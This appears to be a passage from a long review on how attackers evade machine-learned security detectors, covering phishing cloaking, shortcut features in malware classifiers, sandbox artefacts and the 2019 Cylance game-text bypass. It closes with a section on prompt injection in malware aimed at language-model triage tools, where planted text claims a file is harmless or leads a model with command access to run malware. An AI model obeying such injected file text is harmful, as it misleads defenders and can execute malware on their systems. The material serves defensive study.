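|---|---|
| Ordinary pages | 51% |
| Real evasive pages | 63% |
| Altered by researchers: spelling errors | 85% |
| Altered by researchers: visible password | 56% |
| Altered by researchers: extra images | 53% |
| Altered by researchers: new background | 50% |

Spelling errors made participants significantly more suspicious of a page, but the other three alterations did not. Participants knew they were looking for phishing, so they were probably more alert than usual, but they still missed about half of the ordinary phishing pages. They also did slightly worse on brands whose websites they visited often, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

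The real evasive pages were significantly easier to recognise than ordinary phishing pages, which suggests that phishers lose some victims by using crude tactics. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the evasive pages imitated eight brands, while the ordinary ones imitated fifteen and came from a collection published in 2018. Participants' comments don't clearly show that the evasion tactics gave the pages away either. Only 9% of the comments on the real evasive pages mentioned the logo, while 22% mentioned the text. If altered logos do put victims off, phishers have a reason to switch to less visible changes, provided the extra victims are worth the extra work.

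### Keeping the detector away from the page

Many phishers avoid the classifier by cloaking, which means showing harmless content to the automated programs that check pages for security companies. *Inside a Phisher's Mind*, a study of ready-made phishing software from 2016 and 2017, describes filters on the phishers' servers that turned away visitors from the security industry.

Later phishers also did this in the visitor's browser. *CrawlPhish*, a 2021 study, found such code on 35,067 phishing sites, and the share of sites that used it rose from 23% to 34% during data collection. Some of the code waited for the visitor to do something, and some looked for signs that the visitor was a program. Researchers have to guess whether a blurred logo was deliberate, but this code has no obvious purpose except to evade detection. Phishers are evidently willing to use specialised software when it helps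 them, so a lack of skill does not fully explain their crude logos.

Other phishers avoid attention by keeping their campaigns small. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025), in *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, studied messages that had passed five companies' security systems and that employees reported over ten months. Most belonged to small campaigns, so automated systems had little data about them. The phishers had also registered most of the web domains long before sending the messages.

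Some phishers now vary their pages automatically. Cyber Security News' *Hackers Make Phishing Pages Change Their Code Every Time Someone Opens Them* (2026) reports that the Internet Storm Center, a group that monitors online threats, found a login form whose code changed with every visit while its appearance stayed the same. Changing the code makes a page harder to recognise by its similarity to one that a detector has already caught, and phishers can do it without knowing the detector's score.

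### Why phishers may not need more

Phishers may use crude tactics because detectors are so easy to fool that better attacks would be wasted effort, because better attacks cost more than a phishing page earns, or both. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan argue for the second explanation, since most phishing attempts fail anyway and any success against a classifier ends when someone reports the page to a blocklist. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, gave both reasons in a 2022 discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce. He said that plenty of more common attacks already got past detection, and that the expensive part of an attack was building a tool that produces varied examples without a recognisable pattern. That cost has probably fallen since then, as language models can now write much of the software.

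Phishers rarely know which detector will check their page. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh write that attackers prefer changes to the page itself that work against many detectors. This fits Lei and colleagues' test on the browser add-on TrafficLight, where broad changes worked best.

Large platforms add to the attacker's uncertainty. Facebook, for example, checks whether an action is automated, whether the account obtained its access legitimately and whether its behaviour is unusual before it considers the content. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which check was responsible, and so learns little about how to change the message.

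Attackers could search systematically even without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes and keep whichever works best. A gradient mainly makes this search more efficient, and Lei and colleagues' program worked without one.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, still cites the 2022 finding as support for its statement that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. The statement is not based on a new search for such attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues had themselves called for better forensic methods because investigators could not reliably tell whether an attacker had calculated a change or guessed well.

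## What malware classifiers look at in a file

Phishers can rewrite much of a page's code without changing what a visitor sees. Malware authors have similar freedom, because much of a program file has no effect on what the program does. A classifier trained on whole files can still use those parts to tell malicious examples from benign ones.

A static malware detector reads a file without running it, while a dynamic, or behavioural, detector judges what the program does when it runs. According to *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, attackers can manipulate static features more easily than behaviour, but running an unknown program takes time and requires a sandbox, an isolated environment in which it can do no harm.

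### The parts of a program file

Windows programs use a format called Portable Executable. As Perasso and colleagues explain, these files begin with a DOS header and a small DOS program, which exist only for compatibility with older systems. Windows uses the headers that follow to load the program. After these come sections that hold the program's contents, including the compiled code. Each section has to fill a fixed unit of space, so the compiler usually leaves unused bytes, called slack bytes, at the end. Anyone can also append data after the last section, in an area called the overlay.

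Some parts of a file record how the developer built the program. The Rich header, for example, contains information about the compiler but not about what the program does. Malware authors can remove it but often leave it in place, so it can help link different versions of the same malware.

Many static detectors learn from EMBER, a public dataset covering 1.1 million Windows files. EMBER describes each file with 2,381 numbers, which cover its headers, sections, text strings, byte statistics, and imported and exported functions. The imported functions come closest to describing behaviour, since they show which operating system services a program may use.

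### Packing as a sign of malware

A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a routine that restores it when the file runs. Malware authors pack their programs to hide them from scanners, and software companies do it to protect their code from copying. A static detector examines a file without running it, so it mostly analyses the added routine and the compressed or encrypted data, not the original code. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) found packing in about 75% of the malware that one security company had analysed, and in up to 50% of the harmless programs.

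A random forest trained on 3,956 unpacked harmless programs and 3,956 packed malicious ones raised a false alarm on 23.4% of packed harmless programs. In another experiment, the harmless training programs were packed with one set of packers and the malicious ones with another. The classifier learned to label programs by which set of packers had been used, regardless of what the programs did.

However, the classifier kept its error rates fairly low when both classes used the same packers equally often. Most packers leave traces of the original file, such as the headers of compressed archives stored inside it. Aghakhani and colleagues found that these traces helped classification but were not necessarily related to malicious behaviour.

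The classifier did not generalize to unfamiliar packers. The researchers left one packer at a time out of the training data and tested the classifier on programs packed with it. The false-alarm rate was 44% for tElock, 47% for PECompact and 83% for kkrunchy. The researchers also wrote a packer that encrypts the entire program, and the classifier could not tell harmless from malicious files packed with it, even after training on such files.

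Commercial products had a similar weakness. The researchers packed 613 programs from a fresh copy of Windows 10 with Themida, a packer that legitimate companies use, and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through dozens of antivirus scanners. Six of the scanners relied on machine learning and static features, and at least five of the six flagged 553 of the harmless programs, or 90%.

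Such errors can also spread to new detectors. Researchers often take their training labels from VirusTotal, so their data may label a harmless packed program as malware, and a classifier trained on that data may make the same mistake.

### How much of a decision depends on unused bytes

Some neural networks read a program's raw bytes, without features chosen by an expert. Earlier studies had found that these networks focus heavily on metadata such as headers, although one study also found that a network could identify relevant parts of the headers. Perasso and colleagues wanted to measure how much a decision depends on parts of the file that should not matter.

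The researchers examined MalConv and BBDNN, two networks trained on EMBER's files. Their test set contained 210 malicious programs, 30 from each of seven types such as ransomware and keyloggers, and 210 harmless programs from a fresh installation of Windows 11. They measured three suspected sources of spurious correlations (the DOS header, the slack bytes and the overlay) and, for comparison, the compiled code.

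Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline b that contains no information, in this case an empty file. It then moves in small steps from the baseline to the real file x and records how sensitive the network's score F is to each input along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ between b and x

The researchers averaged 50 gradients per file. The result for each input estimates how much it raised or lowered the score. For each region R of the file, they then calculated a share:

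share of R = (sum of IGᵢ² over R) / (sum of IGᵢ² over the whole file)

Suppose a file has only three inputs. One in the code contributes 3 to the score, one in the slack bytes contributes −2 and one in the header contributes 1. The squares are 9, 4 and 1, so the code's share is 9/14, or 64%, and the slack bytes' share is 4/14, or 29%. Squaring removes the sign, so a share shows how strongly a region influenced the score but not in which direction.

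| Network and type of file | Code | Slack bytes | DOS header | Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, harmless | 53.9% | 25.7% | 4.9% | 0% |
| MalConv, malicious | 51.1% | 9.1% | 7.1% | 0% |
| BBDNN, harmless | 48.0% | 40.8% | 2.3% | 0% |
| BBDNN, malicious | 55.3% | 11.2% | 2.7% | 0% |

The code had the largest share in every case, but for harmless files BBDNN gave nearly as much weight to empty space. Perasso and colleagues also scored each network by subtracting the shares of the three suspect regions from the code's share, so a positive score means that the code outweighed all three together. They report 0.29 for MalConv and 0.25 for BBDNN, although the shares in the table give about 0.23 for BBDNN.

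The zeros for the overlay are not reassuring, because the networks usually never reached it. MalConv reads only the first megabyte of a file and BBDNN only the first 100 kilobytes, and most of the files were longer than a megabyte. In the malicious files, nearly a third of the influence came from parts that the researchers did not analyse separately.

A large share for the code doesn't prove that a network recognised harmful behaviour either. Many of the malicious files had a renamed or missing code section, so the researchers used the first section marked as executable in its place. In a packed file, that section may contain little more than the unpacking routine.

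The harmless files also all came from one company's operating system, and other developers' programs may have different patterns of slack bytes. Perasso and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. They did not change any bytes to see whether the verdict changed. That test matters because, in the earlier work on network traffic, altering the three bytes that seemed decisive barely affected the VPN classifier.

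### The same detector on other collections

Testing a static detector on files that someone else collected can show whether its features work beyond its training data. In *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026), Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues at the Polytechnic of Porto trained detectors on EMBER and BODMAS, a collection from 2019 and 2020. They then tested the detectors on four other collections that describe each file with the same 2,381 numbers.

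The table shows the paper's best detector on the original data. This detector combined many decision trees and used 384 of the features. Its threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless files.

| Test collection | Malware caught |
|---|---|
| EMBER and BODMAS, files not used in training | 97.5% |
| TRITIUM, threats found in 2022 | 96.3% |
| INFERNO, malware built with tools for simulated attacks | 86.5% |
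| SOREL-20M, files from about the same years as the training data | 35.5% |
| ERMDS, deliberately disguised files from 2022 | 9.4% |

Vieira and colleagues attribute the poor results to differences between collections, changes over time and obfuscation. Changes over time were probably not the main reason for the drop on SOREL-20M, because the detector did far better on the newer threats in TRITIUM. The choice of algorithm also mattered, since another of their models caught 54.6% of the malware in SOREL-20M.

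Adding ERMDS's disguised files to the training data barely changed the result on familiar files, where the same type of detector caught 96.9% of the malware. But its detection rate on SOREL-20M, a different collection, fell from 35.5% to 6.0%. The study doesn't identify the features responsible for this poor transfer, so it doesn't prove that shortcuts caused it.

### Names and groups of features in Android apps

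Android detectors can do well on features that developers choose almost freely. In *The Illusion of Success*, Tegegn and Rubin (2026) built a deliberately naive classifier that uses only package names, the labels developers use to organise an app's code. They compared it with six published detectors on 115,558 apps from 2011 to 2023. All the apps came from Google Play, which removed the difference in origin that had caused DREBIN's errors in the experiment with Chinese markets. The researchers also removed duplicates and tested only on apps newer than those used for training.

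The naive classifier's F1 score was on average only about 5% below that of DREBIN, the best detector overall, and in one period it beat all six detectors. Some package names belong to widely used code libraries, so they may reveal something about an app's contents, but a developer can rename a package without changing what the code does. Tegegn and Rubin's result shows that a classifier can score well on carefully cleaned data without using meaningful features.

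Bostani, Zhao and Moonsamy (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Android Malware Detection*, tried to give DREBIN more meaningful features. They replaced its individual strings with groups of strings that tend to occur together, on the theory that a group reflects something an app does, such as sending text messages. For each group, the detector computes:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

group feature = 1 if 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) > θ, and 0 otherwise

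Here xⱼ is 1 if the app contains string j, wⱼ reflects how closely that string is related to its group, and θ is a threshold. Suppose θ is 0.75 and two strings have weights of 0.8 and 0.7. Either string alone gives a value below 0.7, so the group feature stays at 0. Both together give 0.82, which sets it to 1. An attacker who adds a single harmless-looking string therefore may not change any of the classifier's input features.

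The researchers trained the detectors on 50,000 apps and attacked them with two programs that alter malware without breaking it. EvadeDroid used no information about the detector's inner workings and could query it only ten times per app. PK-Greedy used full information about the detector, including the new grouping. The researchers also included Sec-SVM, the earlier defence that spreads DREBIN's weights more evenly, in the comparison.

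| Detector | Malware caught, no attack | Altered malware caught, EvadeDroid | Altered malware caught, PK-Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DREBIN | 87.2% | 26.8% | 0.0% |
| Sec-SVM | 77.0% | 31.9% | 6.6% |
| Grouped features | 77.5% | 87.0% | 13.8% |

Bostani and colleagues report a gain of "up to 55%", which is the difference of 55 percentage points between the two defences under EvadeDroid. Against the attacker with full knowledge, the gain was only about 7 points, and the detector still missed 86% of the altered malware. But that attacker had to add an average of 86 features per app to get past the grouped detector, compared with 38 for Sec-SVM.

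A smaller test examined a shortcut more directly. Permission to use the internet was more common in harmless training apps than in malicious ones, so DREBIN treated it as a sign of harmlessness. When the researchers added this permission to malicious apps that lacked it, DREBIN's detection rate on those apps fell from 96.4% to 86.3%, while the grouped detector was unaffected.

It is less clear whether its groups describe what apps do. In the original DREBIN, the strongest sign of harmlessness was again an address in Google's app store. In the new version, it was a group of seven strings that Bostani and colleagues consider relevant to functionality. But three of the seven are web addresses belonging to Alibaba, and three are names of app screens. They could equally reflect code shared by one company's apps. Part of the improvement may therefore come from making the attacker imitate several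 shortcuts at once.

### From the sandbox to real machines

A detector that watches programs run avoids many problems with packing, because a packed program has to unpack itself before it can act. But researchers usually record that behaviour in a sandbox, while a deployed detector has to judge behaviour on customers' computers. In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the difference between the two settings.

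They obtained about a million traces, or records of a program's actions, from an antivirus company's customers in more than 100 countries. The traces dated from January to July 2018 and covered 900 malicious and about 25,000 harmless programs. For comparison, they collected traces for the same period from two commercial sandboxes. They reduced all traces to the same types of action, such as creating a file or starting a process, and trained three kinds of neural network. The table gives the best results when 1% of harmless programs trigger false alarms.

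| Training traces | Test traces | Malware caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | about 95% |
| Sandbox | Real machines | about 17% |
| Real machines | Real machines | about 49% |
| Sandbox, with improved training | Real machines | about 22% |
| Real machines, with improved training | Real machines | about 52% |

Shortcuts explain only part of the drop from 95% to 17%. The programs from real machines were also harder to classify, because the company's earlier checks had failed to identify them as harmless or malicious. When Kaya and colleagues adjusted the mix of malware in the sandbox test to match the mix on real machines, detection fell from 93% to 63%, even though the environment stayed the same.

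Much of the remaining gap came from the sandboxes. In one, made in China, 9% of the training programs interacted with a Chinese web browser, all of them malware. The browser hardly ever appeared in traces from the other sandbox or from real machines. The sandbox's maker had probably installed the browser to make the sandbox resemble a typical Chinese computer, and malware that infects other programs had attacked the browser. The second sandbox, from an American company, had the same problem with Spotify, a music service. Infecting another program is real evidence of malice, but the name of the infected program depends on what the sandbox has installed. The researchers found more than 100 such artefacts.

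Harmless programs also behaved differently in the sandboxes. The launcher for the game platform Roblox, for example, never started a game, presumably because nobody was there to click on one. A detector trained on the sandbox traces therefore had no example of the launcher's most common use.

The endpoint results come from a test set with only about 400 malicious programs, and all the data came from one company's customers. The researchers also chose the best models using the test data, which tends to inflate results. A security company with more data could probably do better than 49%. Detection rose from 35% to 41% to 46% as the researchers trained on a quarter, half and all of their endpoint data, so more data helped, but the gains gave no sign that the gap would close quickly.

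### Malware that checks for a sandbox

Malware authors have long known that analysts run suspicious programs in sandboxes, so some malware checks for signs of a sandbox and stops early or hides its harmful actions if it finds them. Researchers had published methods for detecting such malware by 2010, and sandbox developers have tried to make their systems look more like ordinary computers ever since. Kaya and colleagues cite an estimate that 40% to 80% of malware uses at least one technique for evading sandboxes.

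This evasion created another shortcut. Programs that stop early leave short traces, so short traces in a sandbox were more likely to come from malware, and the detector learned to treat them as suspicious. On real machines, where the malware had no reason to stop, very short traces were no more likely to be malicious than other traces.

The researchers separated malware families that left shorter traces in the sandbox than on real machines, and so were probably evading analysis, from the rest. In the sandbox, the detector caught 90% of the likely evaders and 83% of the others. On real machines, it caught 20% and 23%, a difference too small to mean much because there were only 49 programs in the first group. But the sandbox result shows how malware written to avoid analysis can make a detector look better in testing.

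Kaya and colleagues tried to remove such clues by training the network to represent two traces of the same program similarly, even if the traces came from different sandboxes. Detection on real machines rose only from 20.0% to 21.6%, and fell again when they enforced the similarity more strongly. They suspect that some environment-dependent clues are still useful, for instance when malware recognises one sandbox but not another.

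### When a weak clue is still useful

A detector may work better if it uses a clue that has nothing to do with harm, as long as most malware authors don't bother to hide it. Removing that clue can make detection worse. Both Android defences caught about ten percentage points less unaltered malware than the original DREBIN, so a company whose attackers never adapt would be worse off with either of them.

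How useful a clue is depends on the programs a detector meets. For packing, Bayes' rule gives:

odds of malware, given packing = odds beforehand × P(packed | malicious) / P(packed | harmless)

If 75% of malicious programs and 50% of harmless ones are packed, the figures given by Aghakhani and colleagues, then packing multiplies the odds that a program is malicious by 1.5. Where one program in 100 is malicious, that raises the probability from 1% to about 1.5%. They also cite a study of three million downloads from 2014, in which 58% of malicious and 54% of harmless files used known packers. In that study, packing multiplies the odds by only 1.07, so it barely helps tell the two apart. A classifier can combine many such weak clues, but one trained on packed malware and unpacked harmless programs will give packing far too much weight.

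Attackers' indifference also doesn't protect developers of legitimate software from false alarms. At least five scanners flagged each of 553 harmless Windows programs.

Attackers sometimes manipulate weak clues too. Packed data look random, so many tools infer packing from a file's entropy, a measure of randomness. According to Aghakhani and colleagues, the Zeus malware family inserted selected bytes into its files to keep their entropy low. The researchers also got malware past their own classifier by adding byte sequences common in harmless programs, much as outsiders did with Cylance's product in 2019.

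Relying on a weak clue does less damage if a second detector checks the files that the first one lets through. Kaya and colleagues give the example of static checks that catch 95% of malware, followed by a behavioural detector that catches 80% of the rest, for a total of 99%. If the behavioural detector catches only 17%, as their sandbox-trained one did on real machines, the total falls to just under 96%, and about four times as much malware gets through.

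## The Cylance antivirus bypass of 2019

In July 2019, two researchers in Sydney showed that CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product, would classify well-known malware as harmless if they added text from a computer game to the malware file. BlackBerry had recently bought the product's maker, Cylance, for $1.4 billion. The case is unusually well documented, with public records that include the researchers' account, the company's replies and patents, and an assessment by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps companies and researchers deal with security flaws.

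### The product and its neural network

Traditional antivirus software relies on signatures, which are patterns of code or data unique to known malware. A vendor can write a signature only after analysing a sample, so customers need constant updates. Cylance promised to avoid this with machine learning. Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) reports the company's claim that its product could detect malicious files two years before they existed. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's founder and chief scientist, said the company trained the model on about a billion files and retrained it roughly every six months.

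The researchers, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the security company Skylight Cyber, studied a copy of the product and announced their findings on 18 July. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes a neural network that took 7,000 feature values for each program file and computed a score in three steps:

h₁ = f(Ax)

h₂ = f(Bh₁)

score = f(Ch₂)

Here x is the list of feature values, and A, B and C are tables of weights. The network applies the nonlinear function f to each result, which lets it represent more than a weighted sum. The first two steps each produce 256 intermediate values, and the last produces a single number. The product reported this number on a scale from −1,000 for the most malicious files to 1,000 for the most harmless.

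A neural network, unlike a detector that only adds up weights, can learn to discount harmless-looking text in a file that also contains malicious code, but Cylance's network had evidently not learned this well enough.

### Text from a trusted game

Many of the 7,000 features depended on which pieces of text a file contained. Ashkenazy and Zini took text from the main program of a popular online game and added it to the end of malicious files. The malware still worked because its own code was unchanged. The score rose from −852 to 999 for a slightly modified copy of Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool, and from −1,000 to 545 for WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017.

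The bypass works on the same principle as adding good words to spam. The game's text is real evidence that a file is the game, but it isn't evidence that the rest of the file is harmless.

### A learned shortcut or an engineered exception

Besides the network, the product had a list of exceptions for trusted programs that included the game. Some reports therefore traced the problem to the list. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution by masking malware*, for example, attributed the bias to programmers who had whitelisted the game's files. If that were the whole explanation, the case would show a badly designed exception rather than a shortcut the network had learned.

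Cylance's patents explain how such exceptions can work. Luan, Wolff and Wallace (2019), in *Centroid for improving machine learning classification and info retrieval*, treat each file as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. They look for clusters of files that the main classifier calls malicious but that include no known malware, and draw a region around each cluster with a centre c and a radius r. A new file x counts as harmless if it lies inside such a region:

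√((x₁ − c₁)² + (x₂ − c₂)² + … + (xₙ − cₙ)²) ≤ r

In *Artefact Classification Using Xenospace Centroids*, a later Cylance patent application, Beveridge, Buckingham and colleagues (2020) write that adding regions like these is practical because engineers can change them quickly, whereas retraining a model and distributing it to customers is expensive.

Skylight found a few dozen regions in the product. The researchers considered making malware resemble one of the trusted programs, but thought this was unlikely to work because a file had to match on thousands of features, some of them extremely hard to change. As an invented example, suppose there are only two features, one for a file's text and one for its structure. The trusted game is at (1, 0), with a radius of 0.5, and a malicious file is at (−1, 2). Adding the game's text moves the malicious file to (1, 2). Its text now matches perfectly,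 but the file is still 2 units from the game, so the exception does not apply. A network that gives text too much weight may still classify the file as harmless.

The test results also suggest that the network was at fault. The altered files received a range of scores, and adding the text several times raised their scores further. One would expect this from a network accumulating evidence, but not from an exception that either applies or doesn't.

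The exception list still showed the researchers which programs had given Cylance trouble. They guessed that Cylance had first made an exception for the game and later retrained the network to recognise it as harmless, and that the retraining caused the network to give too much weight to the game's text. Ashkenazy told Vice that the product had been raising false alarms on games. Permeh accepted the general idea, saying it was "entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness" of some attributes in learning what good files look like.

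Outsiders could not examine the training data, so this history remains a guess. Skylight later said that text from many other games worked just as well. This suggests a broader bias towards game software, although Skylight did not say whether those games were also on the exception list.

CERT/CC also mainly blamed the learned model. Its *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass*, published on 1 August 2019, acknowledges that Cylance made some uncommon design choices to achieve whitelisting, but classes over-reliance on specific details as a common weakness of machine learning. The evidence fits a learned shortcut that probably came from the same effort to avoid false alarms as the exception list.

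### How often the bypass worked

Skylight first tested the top ten malware programs on the Center for Internet Security's list for May 2019, then 384 malicious files from online collections. Cylance later ran its own tests.

| Test | Files | Share that got past the product |
|---|---|---|
| Skylight, top ten malware | 10 | 100% |
| Skylight, larger sample, text added once | 384 | about 84% |
| Skylight, larger sample, text added repeatedly | 384 | 88.5% |
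| Cylance, internal tests | not published | 50% |

The figures for the larger sample differ mostly because of how often the researchers added the text. Vice gives about 84% and SecurityWeek's *Researchers Claim They Bypassed Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus* gives over 83%, and both fit 321 or 322 files. Adding the text repeatedly raised the number to 340, the basis for Skylight's claim of "close to 90%". CERT/CC's note repeats the reported result, so its figure of about 85% is not an independent measurement. The average score before the change was about −920, so the product must have recognised nearly all of the files.

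Cylance's 50% is harder to explain. The company did not publish its sample or method, and CERT/CC describes the figure as a "bypass creation success rate", which may not mean the share of files that got through. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference unless Cylance tested very few files, because the margin of error for a random sample of 384 is only about four percentage points. But Skylight did not say how it chose its files, so they may have been unusually easy to disguise. CERT/CC considered the difference unimportant in practice. At either rate, an attacker could find a working bypass with little effort and without knowing how to rewrite malware.

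Cylance objected to the word "universal". BlackBerry Cylance (2019) said that the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. Permeh told Vice that the product also used signatures and fixed rules, though the model took precedence. The signatures and rules should have had an advantage in these tests, because the malware was already well known and its code was still in the files for a signature to match. Yet the product did not stop the altered files that Skylight ran on protected virtual machines. Skylight did not report how many files it ran, so its test shows that the other components could fail, but not how often.

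### The patch

On 21 July, three days after the announcement, Cylance said that it had corrected the scoring on its own servers and would update the software on customers' computers within days. CERT/CC's note includes the company's statement that it had fully fixed the flaw. On 2 August, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, directed users to the note in an alert, *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019).

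The fix did not reach everyone at once. *Product Security Bulletin for CylancePROTECT Bypass Vulnerability*, from the medical-equipment maker BD, lists nine BD products that ran the software. BD was still validating the fix when it issued the bulletin, and told customers who managed their own updates to install a newer version. On 7 September, Skylight reported that the bypass still worked on Cylance's home edition. Cylance had told Skylight that the business edition was safe, but Skylight could not verify this.

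SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes Cylance's description of the fix. The company added checks to its feature extraction software to detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score. It also strengthened the model to detect when certain features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

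The tamper checks work only if the software can tell manipulation from normal variation, and Cylance did not explain how it did so. Petersen's patent record, *Projected Vector Overflow Penalty as Mitigation for Machine Learning Model String Stuffing*, shows how a limit on overweight features might work. The method groups features into buckets and sets a ceiling for each. If the ceiling were 10 and added text pushed a bucket to 60, the method would adjust the file's score for the excess of 50. An attacker could stay below the ceiling, but would then gain less from each bucket. An Eric Petersen is also listed as an inventor on Cylance's 2018 application, but no owner is listed in the record for the overflow penalty, so it doesn't show that Cylance used this method.

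Removing features is the surest way to stop an attacker from exploiting them, but it also discards whatever real information they carried. Ashkenazy expected a thorough fix to take a long time, because Cylance would have to rely much less on text and retrain the model without bringing back the false alarms on games. Permeh thought retraining would not take long. The quick patch doesn't show who was right, because Cylance published no detection or false-alarm rates for the new version.

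### Whether the remaining features were safe

CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the text that Skylight had used and to make similar bypasses harder to find. But it judged that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It reasoned that Cylance's model was a neural network, and that researchers had deceived neural networks in face recognition and self-driving cars' vision systems. There was also some evidence of successful deception in network traffic.

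This was an argument by analogy, and "almost certainly" was a strong conclusion to draw from it. Every pixel in a photograph can change slightly without changing how the photograph looks, but a careless change to a program can break it. CERT/CC itself said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files limits attackers more than the structure of network traffic does.

Later results support its judgement about static malware detectors in general. In the 2020 malware contest that Apruzzese and colleagues describe, for instance, the winning attackers got all their samples past every detector. But neither Skylight nor CERT/CC published a test of the repaired business edition, so the prediction remains unconfirmed for that product.

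CERT/CC advised customers to add other layers of detection, such as on their networks and mail servers, and advised developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning. Hyrum Anderson, then chief scientist at the rival company Endgame, made the same case in Mello's *When machine learning is hacked*. He said that signatures detect known malware at rates close to 100% with almost no false alarms, which makes them better than machine learning at that narrow task.

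Microsoft, which also sells antivirus software, described a different defence later that July. It had trained additional classifiers that could use only signs of malice. In a classifier that adds up weights, where a high score means malicious, this means allowing no negative weights. Adding game text to a file then cannot lower its score. An attacker has to remove or disguise signs of malice instead, which usually takes more work.

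These classifiers caught less malware overall than ordinary ones, just as a spam filter catches less spam when it ignores words typical of legitimate mail. Microsoft therefore ran them alongside its ordinary classifiers. It reported that, on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocked malware that nothing else had caught, but it gave no false-alarm rate.

### The dispute over disclosure

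Researchers who find a security flaw usually tell the vendor privately and give it time to fix the flaw before they publish. Skylight went to Vice first, and Cylance complained that it had not been notified beforehand. In *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, Loeb (2019) called the researchers' conduct "completely irresponsible".

Zini told SecurityWeek that Skylight considered the finding a bypass rather than a software vulnerability, and that prior disclosure is less common for bypasses. He said Skylight did not intend to publish the information needed to carry out the bypass, and had since given that information to Cylance.

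The distinction is weak under CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) quotes that definition as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. An antivirus product that lets known malware run seems to qualify. The paper also cites the rules of CVE, the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, which require an issue to be counted as a vulnerability if the product's owner considers it one. Cylance called this issue a vulnerability in its statement of 21 July.

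CERT/CC's note on the Cylance bypass lists no CVE number. Spring and colleagues, two of whom wrote that note, explain that the CVE catalogue works well for coding errors in machine-learning software but has no established way to handle weaknesses in a trained model. US government agencies usually interpret an order to patch all "known" vulnerabilities as covering only those in the national database, which requires a CVE number for every entry. Many commercial scanning tools also search by CVE number, so an organisation that relied on such tools could easily have missed the problem.

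Skylight's original decision was defensible in one respect, because its first announcement withheld the name of the game and the text. Its decision to publish both about seven weeks later, on 7 September, is harder to defend, because Skylight reported in the same update that the home edition was still vulnerable.

### Whether criminals used the bypass

There appears to be no public evidence that criminals used this bypass. BD had received no reports of its use against BD products, but those are only one company's equipment. PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection* classifies the case as an exercise. A successful bypass raises no alarm, but investigators who later recovered the malware could have noticed the game's text in the file.

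Criminals used similar tactics. Microsoft wrote that attackers "routinely" add harmless features to malware, and gave the example of LockerGoga, ransomware that carried a digital signature from a trusted authority. Trend Micro's *Trickbot, Emotet Use Text About Trump to Evade Detection* describes Trickbot malware samples from early 2020 whose descriptive fields contained passages from news stories. Vitali Kremez, one of the researchers who reported the samples, said the text was meant to get past static machine-learned scanners.

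Those passages came from news coverage, not a game, so they don't show that the attackers had copied Skylight. SC Magazine's *Coronavirus news being used to sneak malware past AV programs* notes that padding malware with news was not new and attackers soon switched to stories about the pandemic. It also says nobody knew how well the tactic worked.

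## Malware that addresses the language model reading it

The game text fooled Cylance's neural network because it contained certain strings, regardless of what they meant. A language model's output depends on what a text means, so a malware author can write to it directly, for example by claiming that a file is harmless or by reporting an error that never happened. Security companies have found both kinds of message in malicious files since 2025. They know much more about the attackers' apparent aims than about whether the messages worked.

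### How a language model triages a file

Security teams use LLM triage to decide which suspicious files need attention. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a study for Cisco Talos, describes a layer of software that extracts text from a file and submits it to a language model. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. A program extracts readable text from the file. For a script, this is the source code itself. For a compiled program, it may be the text strings inside the file or the output of a decompiler, which turns machine code back into approximate source code.
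2. The system places this text in the model's context, meaning everything the model reads before it answers, along with the operator's instructions and the analyst's question.
3. The model gives a verdict or explains what part of the program does. In some systems it can also call tools, for instance to fetch the code of another function, and it reads the results before it continues.
4. Other software or a human analyst acts on the answer.

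Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes set-ups in which models such as OpenAI's o3 operate reverse-engineering software directly, sometimes with permission to run commands. An attacker who deceives a model with that permission can get it to run malware as well as give a wrong verdict. Sandle (2026), in *AI security tools can be manipulated into running malware, researchers warn*, reports that research called Friendly Fire demonstrated this danger.

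A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from the probabilities

P(next token | instructions, question, file contents, answer so far)

A language model receives the operator's instructions and the attacker's file as one sequence. Designers can mark where the file begins and ends and train the model to respect the marks, but the model can still ignore them. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes the lack of a dependable boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content as an architectural weakness of today's models. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by placing an instruction in the untrusted content, hoping the model will follow it.

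### Skynet and other early attempts

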